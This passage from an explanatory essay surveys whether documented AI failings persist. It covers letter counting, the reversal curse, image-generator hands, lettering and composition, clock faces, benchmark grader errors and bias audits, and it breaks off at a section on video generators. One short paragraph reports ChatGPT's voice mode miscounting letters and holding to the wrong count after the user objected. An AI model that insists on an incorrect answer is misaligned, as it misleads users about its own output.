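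Some of the 20 models were released before some of the papers, so their developers could not have trained them on those papers' prompts or responded to the findings. If an effect was already shrinking among these earlier models, memorised prompts and targeted repair are unlikely explanations, unless the problem was already widely known before publication.

One of the expired claims is that models abandon correct answers when a user challenges them, but the result depends heavily on the choice of test. *Who Flips?* gave seven frontier models a coherent argument for a wrong option after they had answered a multiple-choice question correctly. The models switched to the wrong answer between 17.5% and 97.3% of the time. The study separated the argument from social pressure, so a model that has learned to withstand a user's displeasure may still fail this test. Both results can be correct, but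 then developers have repaired something narrower than "abandoning correct answers when challenged."

Zou has faced a version of this objection before. In 2023 he and two colleagues reported large changes in how GPT-4 handled fixed prompts between March and June. Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) replied that they saw no evidence of lost capability. They argued that the model's behaviour had changed in response to certain prompts, and that it now needed slightly different wording to show the same capability. Likewise, when a failure disappears on one wording, the model may have become better at the task or may merely react differently to that wording. Some of the eight failings that persist might also disappear if someone phrased the request differently.

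Some of the original effects were also probably overestimates, because striking results get published and cited more than dull ones. A rerun would then find smaller effects even if the models had never changed. The best check is to run the test on the original model again, but companies retire models quickly. *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* (2026) found that ten of the 15 models named in its own study were no longer available in August. None of Queen and Zou's 20 models is older than July 2024, so for claims from 2022 and 2023, some of the measured decline could be due to errors in the original figures. Overestimates can hardly explain the large declines, such as the drop from 55% fake references to almost none.

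Finally, a trend line describes a group of models, but people use one model at a time. Suppose 17 of the 20 models no longer showed an effect and the other three showed it at full strength. A flat line through the results would be at 15% of the original effect, and the claim would count as expired. Queen and Zou acknowledge that this can happen. Buyers can learn from their result that a failing is avoidable, but they still have to test the model on offer.

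### A bias that the successors kept

*Auditing a Moving Target* (Facchini, 2026), published in the same month, tracked a much less famous effect. Facchini had language models act as venture capital investors. Each model read a start-up's pitch and a short profile of its founder, then decided whether to invest and how much. The pitch stayed the same while the founder's name and university varied. Some founders had attended Harvard, Oxford or Tsinghua, and others the University of Utah, the University of Sussex or the Harbin Institute of Technology. Facchini ran the test in September 2025, September 2026 and October 2026, with 5,400 calls for each model and pitch.

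Founders from the elite universities got more money in all 16 runs on the original pitch, which covered models from five companies. With five other pitches added, the premium was clear in 33 of 36 combinations of model and pitch, and all three exceptions came from OpenAI's gpt-5.6-sol. Facchini doesn't call the premium unfair, because an elite degree might be sensible for an investor to reward. For the same reason, developers had little cause to train it away. The result therefore gives some idea of what happens to a bias that nobody is trying to remove, though only for one task.

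The table compares the 2025 models with the successors their developers offered a year later. Cohen's d is the difference between the two groups' average amounts, divided by the spread of the amounts.

| Developer | Elite premium, older model | Elite premium, successor | Change in Cohen's d |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | €12,966 | €24,987 | 0.37 to 0.34 |
| Google | €32,141 | €21,051 | 0.42 to 0.41 |
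| DeepSeek | €31,421 | €75,055 | 0.24 to 0.77 |
| Mistral | €24,084 | €19,691 | 0.23 to 0.51 |

Under Queen and Zou's rule, none of the four premiums would have expired, since even the smallest successor premium is 65% of the original. The individual changes are uncertain, and only DeepSeek's remains significant after the strictest statistical correction. However, the overall pattern of biases, including those by gender and origin, differed between the older model and its successor in all four pairs.

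Whether a bias grew or shrank can depend on the unit. Mistral's premium fell by 18% in euros but more than doubled in Cohen's d, because the successor's amounts varied much less. OpenAI's nearly doubled in euros but fell slightly in d. This problem can affect relative effect sizes whenever researchers can choose the scale. *From Leniency to Suspicion* (2026), a study of language models as fact-checkers, reports a worse case from its own early stages, in which a rescaled measure suggested that training had removed a bias whose raw size had grown.

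The bias also took a different form in DeepSeek's successor. Among founders who received funding, the elite premium fell from €30,435 to €9,403, so a rerun that measured only those amounts would have shown a much weaker bias. But the gap in the chance of getting funded rose from 7 to 33 percentage points. The total bias more than doubled, and most of it was now in the decision to invest rather than the size of the investment.

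Successive models often differ in other tests too. *The Moving Target* compared three generations of each of four open model lines (Yi, Qwen, Mistral and Gemma) on five benchmarks related to trustworthiness. Scores changed between neighbouring generations by considerably more than chance would explain. The measure counts improvements as well as setbacks.

A model may change without a new release. Facchini sent identical prompts to gpt-4.1-2025-04-14, a dated version of an OpenAI model, in September 2025 and again a year later. The elite premium fell from 0.47 to 0.37 in Cohen's d, and a premium for French names disappeared. A third test five weeks later gave an elite premium of 0.38, so the drop wasn't just variation between runs. Together, the nine measured effects changed more than chance would explain (p = 0.005), but no single change remained significant after the strict correction.

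The cause is unknown. OpenAI says it changes its server configuration a few times a year and that this can alter a model's output. It could also have put a different model behind the same name, and the replies Facchini saved in 2025 don't show which model produced them. A developer or customer who measures a residual error once may therefore rely on a figure that no longer applies, even if the model's name hasn't changed. OpenAI plans to shut down this version on January 14, 2027, after which outsiders won't be able to repeat the comparison.

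## Counting letters and reversing facts

In Queen and Zou's rerun, 44% of old failings had disappeared by September 2026, including miscounting letters, while the failure to reverse a learned fact had only weakened. Researchers understand the causes of both unusually well, so they can explain why repairs helped more with counting letters than with reversing facts.

### Why "strawberry" hides its letters

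Before a language model processes a text, a program cuts the text into tokens and replaces each token with a number. Common sequences of letters get a token of their own, as Conde, Martínez and colleagues explain in *Can ChatGPT Learn to Count Letters?* (2025). GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024 with about 200,000 different tokens, handles "measurement" as one token and "girlfriend" as two, "girl" and "friend". It handles "strawberry" as "st", "raw" and "berry". (The paper prints the first piece as "str", which would give the word a fourth r.)

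The network therefore receives three numbers, and the third doesn't indicate that its token contains two r's. The network has to learn this from training text that spells words out. Developers accept this drawback because tokens save computation. "The capital of Spain is Madrid" has 25 letters, but GPT-4o produces it in six steps.

A model can avoid the problem by spelling the word out before it counts. Once it has written "s, t, r, a, w" and so on, each letter is a separate token, and it can keep a running tally. OpenAI's o1 was an early model trained to reason in this way. A model with a code tool can instead run a line such as "strawberry".count("r"), which returns 3. The model only has to copy the word, which doesn't require knowing its letters.

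Developers can also train a model on examples of the task. In early 2025, Conde and colleagues asked GPT-4o to count the r's in 7,790 English words, and it failed on 15.25% of them. They then trained copies of it on a separate set of words, each copy on a single letter. The table gives the failure rates on the test words.

| Model | Counting "r" | Counting "a" | Counting "m" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original GPT-4o | 15.25% | 12.98% | 11.77% |
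| Trained on "r" | 0.74% | 12.62% | 1.60% |
| Trained on "a" | 8.42% | 0.44% | 4.85% |
| Trained on "m" | 5.28% | 13.00% | 0.55% |

Training removed at least 95% of the failures for the letter it covered, a gain of about 1.3 nines. The gain held for words that weren't in the training set, and some of it carried over to other letters. But training on "r" or "m" didn't improve the counting of "a", and Conde and colleagues don't explain why. A developer who had tested only "r" and "m" might have concluded that the model had learned to count letters in general.

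### Unfamiliar words and other letter tasks

In *CharBench*, Uzan and Pinter (2025) tested seven models on strings of four to ten letters sampled from a large text collection. GPT-4o did best, counting a given letter correctly 89% of the time. It was right only 66% of the time about how many different letters a string contained, and 63% to 65% of the time about where a letter first or last appeared. All seven models are now old. The gap could be explained by developers having trained them on the famous letter-counting question, but finding a position may also be harder than counting.

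Some small models can hardly count letters. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) reports that versions of Llama 3.2, Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 2, all released in 2024, did about as well as random guessing, which would be right 33% of the time. The Gemma and Qwen models nearly always gave the same answer, usually "1". A model that nearly always answers "1" would score well on a test in which most words contain the letter once.

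*SyntaxBench* (Larni, Nahed and colleagues, 2026), the most recent test of this kind, had eight small and medium-sized, freely downloadable models count the characters in obscure English words and in random strings of the same lengths. It included no frontier models. With reasoning switched off, accuracy on English words fell from 98% for single-token words to 46% for words of six or more tokens. With reasoning on, it fell from 100% to 75%. The models tested with and without reasoning were partly different, so reasoning may not account for the whole difference.

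Words with more tokens are usually longer, and Uzan and Pinter had found that a word's length affected counting more than its number of tokens did. The random strings are better evidence that tokens matter, because they match the English words in length. A tokenizer cuts random strings into shorter pieces, averaging 1.9 characters against 3.2 for English, and the models counted their letters more accurately. If unfamiliar material had caused the errors, the models should have done worse on the random strings.

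The larger models in this test mostly scored above 90% on the easier tasks, such as stating a word's length or recognising a palindrome. They were far worse at extracting the text between two numbered positions, say the 900th and the 920th character, in a document of 200 to 500 words. The best model succeeded 6.75% of the time. Long counts should lead to roughly this result, because errors accumulate. A model that handles each letter correctly 99.9% of the time gets through a ten-letter word without an error 99% of the time, but through 2,000 letters only 14% of the time. An ordinary program can do the same task in one line of code, and Larni and colleagues recommend using such a program.

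Giving the network the letters directly helps with some tasks. *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling* (2026) added spelling information to the tokens of a model with 816 million parameters, or adjustable weights. The model's accuracy at counting letters rose by 14.8 percentage points, but it still scored 0% at spelling words backwards because it wrote them forwards every time. *Byte Language Models* (2026) describes models that process text as bytes, which in English are single characters, instead of tokens. After further training, these models swapped letters within a word correctly at least 99.5% of the time, while the comparison models did so at most 18% of the time.

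For frontier models, the main evidence is Queen and Zou's finding that the effect has largely disappeared, but the improvement hasn't reached every product. In September 2026, a widely shared video showed ChatGPT's voice mode counting three e's in "seventeen", which has four. *ChatGPT Straight Up Tries to Gaslight User After Being Confronted* (Landymore, 2026) reports that it gave this answer even though it spelled the word correctly, letter by letter, so spelling out a word doesn't guarantee a correct count. An OpenAI employee replied that an older model, GPT-Live-1, had answered. The software can pass questions to a stronger model but hadn't done so, even after the user objected.

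### Why "A is B" does not teach "B is A"

In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) trained GPT-3 on invented facts such as "The composer of 'Abyssal Melodies' is Uriah Hawthorne". They used 30 facts with the description first and 30 with the name first, each in 30 wordings. They then asked the model about the facts in both directions.

| Order in training | Question in the same order | Question in the reverse order |
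|---|---|---|
| Description, then name | 96.7% correct | 0.1% correct |
| Name, then description | 50.0% correct | 0.0% correct |

When Berglund and colleagues reversed the order, the model gave the right name no higher a probability than a random name. Trying other model sizes, more paraphrases, a question-and-answer format and a dataset of 40,000 documents did not help. Neither did including other facts in both orders so that the model could learn that facts are reversible.

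They found a similar gap for real people. GPT-4, the leading model of 2023, could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but given the parent, it could name the celebrity only 33% of the time. For instance, it named Mary Lee Pfeiffer as Tom Cruise's mother but couldn't name her son. The actual gap is wider, because the 33% covers only pairs for which GPT-4 had already named the parent. The 33% also counts one correct answer in ten attempts as a success (pass@10).

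The blog post *Challenging AI Paper Claims with Practical Replication* cites the reversal curse as a supposedly fundamental limit that rests on a flawed experiment. Training on a few dozen invented facts does differ from ordinary training on vast amounts of text. But several later teams, using other models and larger datasets, also found near-zero accuracy on the reversed questions after standard training on facts stated in one direction.

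The cause is the training objective. A language model learns to predict the next token, so training on a sentence that runs from A to B adjusts the weights to make B more likely after A. The survey *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) explains that this adjustment need not strengthen the weights that lead from B to A. A printed phone book has the same limitation. It lists numbers by name, so finding the owner of a number means reading through the entries.

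*Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2026) proves that a much simplified one-layer network, trained on forward facts alone, gives every candidate name the same score when asked the reverse question. This agrees with what Berglund and colleagues measured in GPT-3.

### Attempts to repair reversal

The most direct repair is to train on facts in both directions. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained models on all the text twice, once forwards and once with the word order reversed but names left intact. This greatly improved answers to reversed questions. They argue that even the whole internet isn't enough without such a step, because word frequencies follow Zipf's law. Writers mention famous facts in both orders but may mention an obscure fact in only one.

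Ma and colleagues avoided reversed facts altogether. They added sentences with no new information, such as "The name of Alice is Alice", and a model with a billion parameters went from almost no correct reversals to about 50%. The reason is that training their simplified network favours the weight matrix with the smallest nuclear norm, a measure of the matrix's overall size and complexity. Take one couple, Alice and Bob, and let x be the strength of the reverse link from Bob to Alice. If the forward link has strength 1 and training requires nothing else, the norm is 1 + |x|, which is smallest when x = 0. The added sentences also require links of strength 1 from Alice to Alice and from Bob to Bob, and the norm becomes

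√(3 + x² + 2|1 − x|)

This is about 2.24 when x = 0 but only 2 when x = 1, so training now favours learning the reverse link.

Other researchers changed what the model has to predict. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) found that GLM, a model trained to fill in missing stretches of text, correctly answered about 80% of reversed questions on a task where Llama answered none. In *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026) investigated why this kind of training works. On reversed questions about invented celebrities, a model that fills in hidden words reached 86.4% accuracy, and a next-token model with added practice at filling in hidden words reached 45.0%. Both fell to zero when the researchers never hid the name that the reversed question asks for during training.

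Coda-Forno and colleagues also compared the networks' internal states for a fact and its reverse. The two states were far apart. The training had apparently made the networks store the reverse as a separate fact, without teaching them that both contain the same information.

A general rule for reversing sentences could also produce false statements. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) cautions that reversing "A is B" doesn't always give a valid fact. If Alice is a doctor, the doctor somebody asks about could still be someone else.

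### Adding examples or changing the method

*Improving Latent Generalization Using Test-time Compute* (Chaudhry, Thiagarajan and Lampinen, 2026) reports a Google DeepMind experiment that compared extra training examples with written-out reasoning. The researchers taught Gemini 2.5 Flash two sets of invented facts and, for the first set only, added examples of what follows from the facts, including reversals. These examples improved the model's answers about the first set but made no measurable difference on the second. On pure reversals, even the gain on the first set probably came from test questions that had appeared among the examples.

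Another copy of the model learned to recall facts and reason about them in writing before it answered. This skill carried over to the second set. When an answer required combining two facts, such as "dogs are mammals" and "mammals are warm-blooded", the model did much better than with added examples, because writing down the first fact let it look up the second.

A pure reversal has no such intermediate step. When asked to name the free-diver who swam with the Kraken, the model went through the names it had learned, recalled each person's description and compared it with the question. This produced some correct answers, but success on a single attempt remained low because the model often failed to list the right name as a candidate or made mistakes when checking. The experiment had only 120 names to search, while a model looking for the child of an obscure parent may have millions.

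Spelling works better because it requires only limited knowledge. A model that knows the spelling of its roughly 200,000 tokens can spell any word, including a newly invented one, and can use the same procedure to count the letters in each. N in Bishop and Bloomfield's bound is therefore finite and fairly small. Facts have no such common set of parts. Knowing who Tom Cruise's mother is doesn't help a model identify anyone else's mother, so each fact stored in only one direction is almost a separate fault.

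Extra examples are sometimes the broader repair. Training models to count "r" also helped them count "m", and the sentences about Alice being Alice helped with facts that those sentences didn't reverse. Golovneva and colleagues' method covers every fact in the training text, so no one has to find the failures first. But it covers only those facts, and the model has to process the whole text again in reverse.

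The most reliable way to fix reversal errors is to put the fact in the prompt. Berglund and colleagues found that GPT-4 could easily reverse a fact given this way, and in Chaudhry and colleagues' tests, this method worked better on pure reversals than reasoning from memory. A search engine can supply the text, since a search for "Mary Lee Pfeiffer" finds a page about Tom Cruise whichever name comes first in the text. This works for both new and old facts, but only if somebody has written them down and the software runs the search.

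Mary Lee Pfeiffer is no longer a good test of a model's memory. Since 2023, articles about the reversal curse have named her son, often in the order that was once rare. A model that now answers correctly may have just learned the sentence from those articles. To test whether it can reverse facts, testers need people who haven't been used as examples.

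## Image generators: hands, lettering and scenes with several objects

Tokens also cause trouble for image generators, which receive their prompts as tokens. In 2022 these programs often drew hands with extra fingers, signs in no known alphabet, and scenes in which the requested objects had the wrong properties. By late 2026 the best of them spell short signs correctly and usually arrange a few objects as asked, but they still make mistakes in complicated scenes, especially with hands.

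Stable Diffusion, a free generator from 2022, has three main parts. A text encoder turns the prompt into lists of numbers, a network removes noise from a compressed version of the picture, and a decoder expands the result to full size. The compressed version of a 512 × 512 picture is a grid of 64 × 64 cells, so each cell stands for 8 × 8 pixels. A hand 40 pixels wide is about five cells across, and those cells have to represent five fingers and the gaps between them.

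The text encoder, CLIP, comes from a system that OpenAI trained to match pictures with captions. Exact spelling and word order rarely matter for picking out the right picture, so CLIP retains little of either. It also accepts only 77 tokens, so the software cuts off the rest of a longer prompt.

### Hands

Many photographs contain hands, but few show them clearly. *HanDrawer* (2025) attributes the errors in generated hands to a shortage of good pictures of gestures and to the hand's small size and intricate shape. Many hands are also partly hidden, for example behind a cup, so a photograph may show only two or three fingers, with nothing to indicate where the others are.

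Better photographs don't solve the problem on their own. *Understanding Hallucinations in Diffusion Models through Mode Interpolation* (2024) describes a generator that drew extra fingers even though it was trained only on 5,000 clear photographs of hands opening and closing against a white background. The suggested cause is mode interpolation, in which a network also produces blends of different kinds of training picture. A blend of two finger positions could show two fingers instead of one.

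Higher resolution helps, as expected from the grid of cells. *HandRefiner* (2023) presents a program that redraws malformed hands in finished pictures. The paper mostly leaves out very small hands because a higher-resolution generator such as SDXL can fix them.

Post-training also reduces anatomical errors. In *Anatomically Plausible Human Image Generation via Synthetic Localized Preferences*, Li, Shi and colleagues (2026) started with generated pictures that people had checked for correct anatomy, and spoiled one part of each, such as a hand. They then trained two older generators, SDXL and FLUX.1-dev, to favour the unspoiled version. The rest of the picture hardly differed, so the training couldn't reward better lighting by mistake. After training on just over 10,000 such pairs, both generators made fewer anatomical errors. Training the preference too strongly seemed to lower overall picture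 quality, so Li and colleagues capped it. Their automatic judge's ratings matched people's 82% of the time, which isn't enough to distinguish an error rate of 5% from one of 1%.

Hands are still a common failure in demanding scenes. In *When Composition Doesn't Add Up*, Hu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had people inspect 600 pictures made by Midjourney, Imagen and FLUX from deliberately complicated prompts. Most viewers found no defect in 136 of the roughly 300 pictures of objects and scenes (about 45%), but in only 18 of the roughly 300 pictures of people and hands (about 6%). Some of the defects, such as an artificial look, were not anatomical. However, a hand defect was the most common label in all five collections of labelled image defects that *ArtifactLens* (2026) compares.

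These studies used different prompts and judges, so their figures can't be combined to show a trend, and none tested the strongest generators of late 2026. It is plausible that generators have become better at drawing hands, but any improvement has been poorly measured.

### Lettering

Letters are small too, and one misplaced stroke can ruin them. Tokens make the task harder because an encoder that receives "strawberry" in three pieces may pass on little about its letters, so the network has to learn from pictures which shapes go with which piece. It has more examples of words that often appear on signs than of rare ones, which may be why Gemini misspelled "vibrissae" on Smith's possum.

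Stable Diffusion 3 (2024) stored four times as many numbers in each cell of the compressed picture as earlier versions did, and added a larger text encoder. Its developer, Stability AI, found that removing that encoder harmed lettering more than it harmed the look of the pictures or their general match to the prompt. So at least part of the improvement in lettering came from a change in architecture.

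Some generators now spell most words correctly. *LLaDA-Image* (2026) reports a word accuracy of 89% for pictures with two pieces of text and 86% for pictures with five. If errors are independent, a generator that gets 86% of words right produces a flawless five-word sign 47% of the time (0.86⁵). The leading products do better. In an informal comparison by the software developer Meow Apps (2026), updated in December, only Gemini 2.5 Flash Image, from 2025, still got words wrong.

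Image generators still often fail when text has to satisfy several conditions. *GenOlympiad* (Hu, Bell and Zheng, 2026) contains 801 prompts written to be as hard as possible, including one for a page of twelve rhyming lines that all end in "-ation". On the prompts about text, Google's Nano Banana Pro met every condition 41.5% of the time, the best result for an image generator, and OpenAI's GPT-Image-2.5 did so 30.4% of the time.

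GPT-Image-2.5's score rose to 62.2% when a language model, GPT-5.6 Sol, rewrote the prompts first. This removed nearly half of the failures without changing the image generator, which suggests that many of them came from errors in working out what to write.

GPT-6 Astra, which wrote code for a web page instead of drawing, reached 65.4%. A browser takes its letters from a font, so they are always well formed. However, an automatic judge scored GPT-6 Astra's pictures lower for looks, at 4.61 out of 10 compared with 5.51 for GPT-Image-2.5.

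### A bet on five pictures

In 2022, OpenAI's DALL-E 2 was bad at composition, which means combining objects, properties and relations into one scene. When asked for an astronaut holding a fox that wears lipstick, it would put the lipstick on the astronaut.

The blogger Scott Alexander wrote in June 2022 that a slightly better language model would probably solve most such problems. A commenter called Vitor replied that the systems lacked an internal model of the world and that this was the heart of the matter. Astral Codex Ten's *Now I Really Won That AI Bet*, written by Alexander, recounts how they bet $100 on five prompts:

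- a stained-glass woman in a library, with a raven on her shoulder and a key in the raven's mouth
- an oil painting of a man in a factory looking at a cat in a top hat
- digital art of a child crossing a desert on a llama with a bell on its tail
- a 3D render of an astronaut in space holding a fox that wears lipstick
- pixel art of a farmer in a cathedral with a red basketball

Alexander would win if the best generator available on June 1, 2025 got three of the five scenes right in every detail. The generator had ten attempts at each scene, and one correct picture was enough. This measure, called pass@10, is lenient because a generator that got a scene right on only 7% of attempts would still pass it about half the time (1 − 0.93¹⁰ ≈ 52%).

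| Date | Generator | Scenes judged correct |
|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | DALL-E 2 | 0 |
| September 2022 | Imagen | 3 (Alexander), 1 (Surge AI) |
| January 2024 | DALL-E 3 | 2 (Surge AI) |
| Late 2024 | Imagen 3 | 3 (Alexander) |
| June 2025 | GPT-4o | 5 (Alexander) |

Alexander first claimed victory after three months. Readers objected, so Surge AI, a data-labelling company, had its staff examine the pictures, and they accepted only the cat. The llama's bell looked more like a globe, and the basketball was closer to orange than red. Alexander withdrew the claim. Forecasters on Metaculus' *In 2023, will an image model win Scott Alexander’s bet on compositionality* (2022) were also too optimistic. They put the chance of a win that year at 90%, but DALL-E 3 fell one scene short.

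Judges still disagreed about Imagen 3 in late 2024. Alexander credited it with three of the five scenes, while *Checking in on Scott's composition image bet with Imagen 3* credited it with four. There was less to dispute with GPT-4o, which drew all five correctly on its first attempts. The official judge, the writer Gwern, agreed in June 2025 that Alexander had won.

Marcus, in *Scott Alexander’s Misleading Victory Lap*, accepted the result of the bet but denied that generators had mastered composition. The prompts had been public for three years, so developers could have trained on them. He asked GPT-4o for a row of five figures, including a one-armed person, a five-legged dog and a doctor carrying a bicycle without wheels, and it failed all four times. He predicted that such failures would still be easy to find at the end of 2027.

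Marcus also reported that GPT-4o correctly drew a nightclub scene in which a scientist balances a red basketball on a blue frisbee. This combination is unlikely to have been in its training data, which counts against memorisation as the full explanation. Alexander found a prompt that GPT-4o couldn't get right, describing a fox with lipstick, a basketball, a newspaper with a given headline, and a raven holding a key. He compared this failure to a person trying to remember a long request after hearing it once, and expected generators to overcome it by drawing one part at a time and checking the prompt in between.

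The computer scientist Ernest Davis, who has often written with Marcus, retested ChatGPT on a fixed set of 17 prompts about odd objects and body parts (*Rerunning experiments on text to image generation with unusual object/body part specifications*, 2025). He gave it three tries at each prompt and described its mistakes after each failure. ChatGPT had failed on 11 of the prompts in November 2024. Eight months later it failed on only four of those 11, and most of its wrong pictures were closer to the request. The prompts had been public since 2022, so developers could have trained on these too, but if they did, four of the known failures remained. Davis also added a new prompt, for a bicycle with both pedals visible and correctly aligned, and ChatGPT failed on it.

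By April 2026, an image generator could draw a scene with many more relations between objects. Willison posted a picture by ChatGPT Images 2.0 in which a police car chases a pelican on a bicycle. An astronaut rides the pelican, and a horse rides the astronaut. "Horse rides astronaut" had been one of Marcus's standard examples of failure since 2022. Willison couldn't explain why the astronaut had gripping toes.

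### When the grader falls behind

Hand-picked prompts can't establish an error rate, so researchers use benchmarks. GenEval, from 2023, has 553 prompts of six kinds: one object, two objects, colour, number of objects, relative position, and two objects with a colour each. A program scores the pictures, using one network to find the objects, CLIP to identify their colours, and a formula to compare their positions.

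*GenEval 2* (Kamath, Chang and colleagues, 2025) checked that program against more than 23,000 human judgments of GenEval pictures. The table shows some of the results.

| Generator | Correct according to the program | Correct according to people |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 44.8% | 42.5% |
| SDXL | 53.5% | 56.6% |
| FLUX.1-dev | 62.9% | 73.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Image | 75.4% | 93.1% |

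The program had learned to find objects from an older set of photographs, in which dining tables usually have chairs or people around them. It could miss a table that a newer generator drew differently. It also tended to reject a suitcase under a table, because the two objects overlap in the picture.

People judged 57.5% of Stable Diffusion 2.1's pictures wrong, but only 3.3% of Gemini's when a language model first expanded the prompts, an improvement of 1.2 nines. By the program's scoring, the failure rate fell only from 55.2% to 17.9%, or half a nine. Most of the remaining errors it counted were its own scoring mistakes, so a developer who trusted it might have concluded that the image generators' errors were approaching a floor.

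A later check found the same problem. The program had marked 227 pictures by the system described in *EPIC* (2026) as wrong, and GPT-5.5 judged 190 of them correct. Developers have also begun to train on prompts like GenEval's. *UniEvo-VL* (2026) reports doing so with no overlap between the training and test prompts, but such training could still raise GenEval scores more than it improves results in ordinary use.

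Another benchmark, T2I-CompBench, covers colour, shape, texture, 2D and 3D positions, other relations, object counts, and complex combinations. The validation set of its extended version has 2,394 prompts, according to *Anchoring and Steering Diffusion* (2026). The original version also relies on object detectors and image-text matching, so its scores for recent generators may have the same fault.

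Kamath and colleagues built GenEval 2 as a harder test. Each of its 800 prompts contains three to ten "atoms" (objects, properties, numbers or relations). For example, "three pink pigs jumping over a sheep" has five. The best generator in their human evaluation, Qwen-Image, got 85.3% of atoms right, but it got every atom right in only 35.8% of prompts.

Most of this gap comes from errors adding up, as they do in long letter counts. If errors are independent, a generator that gets 85.3% of atoms right completes 62% of three-atom prompts (0.853³) and 20% of ten-atom prompts (0.853¹⁰). The average over the eight prompt lengths is 38%, close to the measured 35.8%. On the longest prompts, the leading generators scored close to zero, well below the calculated rate, so crowded scenes add some difficulty of their own. Even without that added difficulty, a generator needs to get about 99% of atoms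 right to complete nine out of ten ten-atom prompts.

### Clocks at ten past ten

Some errors occur because nearly all photographs of a subject show it the same way. Watches in advertisements usually show 10:10, and generators tend to draw that time even when the prompt gives another. In *It's Always 10:10*, Cazzaniga (2026) tested 52 generators in October. The prompts that specified times asked for three clocks showing 2:35, 6:50 and 11:20. When the prompt gave no times, all three clocks showed 10:10 in 67% of pictures.

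Cazzaniga then tried three ways of specifying the times on the 20 newest generators. With the times in digits, all three clocks were right in 34% of pictures. Describing the position of each hand in words gave 30%. Adding a simple drawing of the dials to that description raised the figure to 75%. The drawing may have done more than show the angles of the hands, because its plain dials may have been easier for some generators to copy.

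The table gives the number of pictures with all three clocks right for five generators, adding up tests on two platforms.

| Generator | Times in digits | With a drawing of the dials |
|---|---|---|
| GPT 2.5 Sunburst | 27 of 27 | 27 of 27 |
| Nano Banana 2.1 | 23 of 27 | 27 of 27 |
| Nano Banana Pro | 3 of 27 | 9 of 27 |
| Ideogram 4.5 | 0 of 27 | 24 of 27 |
| Flux.3 | 0 of 27 | 15 of 27 |

These failures are mostly systematic. Some generators nearly always succeed and others nearly always fail. With digits, 43% of individual clocks were right, and all three clocks were right in 34% of pictures. If errors had been spread evenly and at random, all three would have been right in only 8% of pictures (0.43³). GPT 2.5 Sunburst and its sister model Flare made no mistakes in 108 pictures from text alone, so their failure rate on these three times is probably below 3%.

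Ideogram's result with the drawing shows that it can draw the hands at these angles, but not from text alone. In an earlier trial, Seedream 4 4K printed the requested times in small windows on the dials and left the hands at 10:10.

Generators have a similar problem with wine glasses. According to OpenRouter's *Media benchmarks*, nearly every photograph of wine shows the glass about a third full, so generators draw it that way even when the prompt asks for a glass filled to the brim. Some 2026 models can draw a full glass. *OpenAI's Image 2 Just Killed the King* describes a GPT Image 2 picture with a full glass and a clock showing a time close to the requested 3:50.

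Single pictures are weak evidence, though. The design company Mew Design presented a picture of a full glass beside a clock showing 11:15 as proof of Nano Banana Pro's ability, but in Cazzaniga's test the same generator got all three clocks right in only 3 of 27 pictures. Three clocks are harder to get right than one, and people are more likely to share a success than a failure.

Güzelant, Sunagad and colleagues (2026), in *Continuous Angular Control in Text-to-Image Generation via Geometric Token Encoding*, repaired the clock problem in an old generator by giving it the angles as numbers. For h hours and m minutes, measured clockwise from 12, the angles in degrees are

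hour hand = 30 × (h + m/60), minute hand = 6 × m

At 2:35 the hour hand is at 77.5° and the minute hand is at 210°. The software supplies the sine and cosine of each angle instead of the angle itself, because 359° and 1° are almost the same direction but very different numbers. Four generators from 2022 to 2024 placed both hands within 6° of the correct angles in fewer than 1% of pictures. After training on clocks with known angles, Stable Diffusion 2.1 did so in 63% to 78% of pictures, depending on who or what read the clocks.

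The same four generators also did poorly at a close variant, drawing a given fraction of a pizza or another round object, where they succeeded about 20% of the time. The new method reached 89.5%, and 88.8% on kinds of object it hadn't trained on. But Güzelant and colleagues had to train separately for clocks and fractions, although both tasks depend on angles. Drawing a wine glass filled to a given level would need another fix, since the level isn't an angle.

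### Did the errors move to harder prompts?

*GenOlympiad* tested GPT 2.5 Sunburst, which got every clock right, under the name GPT-Image-2.5. The model met all conditions on only 13.2% of the prompts about quantity and precision, which include exact angles, instrument readings and large numbers of objects. The table shows how often four generations of OpenAI's generator met every condition on the same prompts, which helps show whether such errors are new.

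| Generator | Text | Prompts against common sense | Quantity and precision | All prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Image-1 | 11.4% | 7.0% | 2.7% | 5.2% |
| GPT-Image-1.5 | 10.1% | 10.1% | 5.6% | 6.0% |
| GPT-Image-2 | 20.8% | 14.0% | 5.2% | 10.2% |
| GPT-Image-2.5 | 30.4% | 23.0% | 13.2% | 14.9% |

The older versions did worse on these prompts, so the errors aren't a side effect of fixes for other errors. Testers moved on to harder prompts after generators had learned the easier ones. Hu, Bell and Zheng chose prompts that are difficult for current generators, which puts the newest models at a disadvantage in the comparison. Averages could still hide individual prompts that an older version got right and a newer one gets wrong.

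Progress was much slower on the hard prompts. The failure rate fell from 94.8% to 85.1% over four generations, an improvement of about 0.05 of a nine. On GenEval's simple scenes, the improvement from Stable Diffusion 2.1 to Gemini 2.5 Flash Image was 1.2 nines. If users respond to better generators with longer and more exact requests, they may notice little change in how often a picture is wrong, even though the generator has improved on every kind of request.

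Errors on simple scenes and short signs have therefore decreased, while the errors on hard prompts were already present in earlier models. Whether a known error disappears also depends on the developer. FLUX.1 almost never drew a clock showing the requested time. Two generations later, Flux.3 still got none of its 27 pictures right when the prompt gave the time in digits, while OpenAI's generator got all of them right.

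## Video generators and the laws of motion

A video has to show how objects move as well as how they look. Most video generators work much like image generators, but they remove noise from a compressed version of a whole clip. In 2024, OpenAI described scaling up such models as "a promising path towards building general purpose simulators of the physical world". Researchers call such a simulator a world model. A generator that had learned the law of gravity would show every object falling correctly, including objects no developer had thought of testing, while one trained on many examples of falling objects without learning the law would need an example of each new kind of situation.

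Kang, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *How Far is Video Generation from World Model*, tested which of these happens. They made their own training videos because nobody knows exactly which situations a collection of internet videos contains.

### Balls in a simulator

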